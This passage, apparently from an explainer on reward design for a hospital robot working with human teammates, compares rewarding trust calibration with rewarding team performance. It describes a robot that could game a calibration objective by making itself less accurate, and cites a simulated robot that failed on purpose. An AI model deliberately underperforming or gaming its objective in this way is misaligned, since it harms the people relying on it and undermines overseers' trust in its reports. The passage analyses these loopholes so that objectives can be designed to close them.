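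One reply is to reward calibration instead. Warmsley and colleagues describe the higher trust in their experiment as a by-product of calibration. Rewarding calibration removes the incentive to hide errors from Ruth, but it treats a harmless misjudgement about a storeroom the same as a harmful one about a ward. The robot could also meet this goal by getting worse. Omar thinks 60% of its reports are right, so lowering its accuracy to 60% would make his trust perfectly calibrated.

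Rewarding team performance closes this loophole, because a less accurate robot slows the team down. It also gives the most weight to the misjudgements that lose the team the most time. But this goal led Chen and colleagues' simulated robot to fail on purpose. A safer version would score the hospital robot on the team's total time, including penalties for missed dummies, and forbid deliberate errors and any claim about its accuracy that its record doesn't support.
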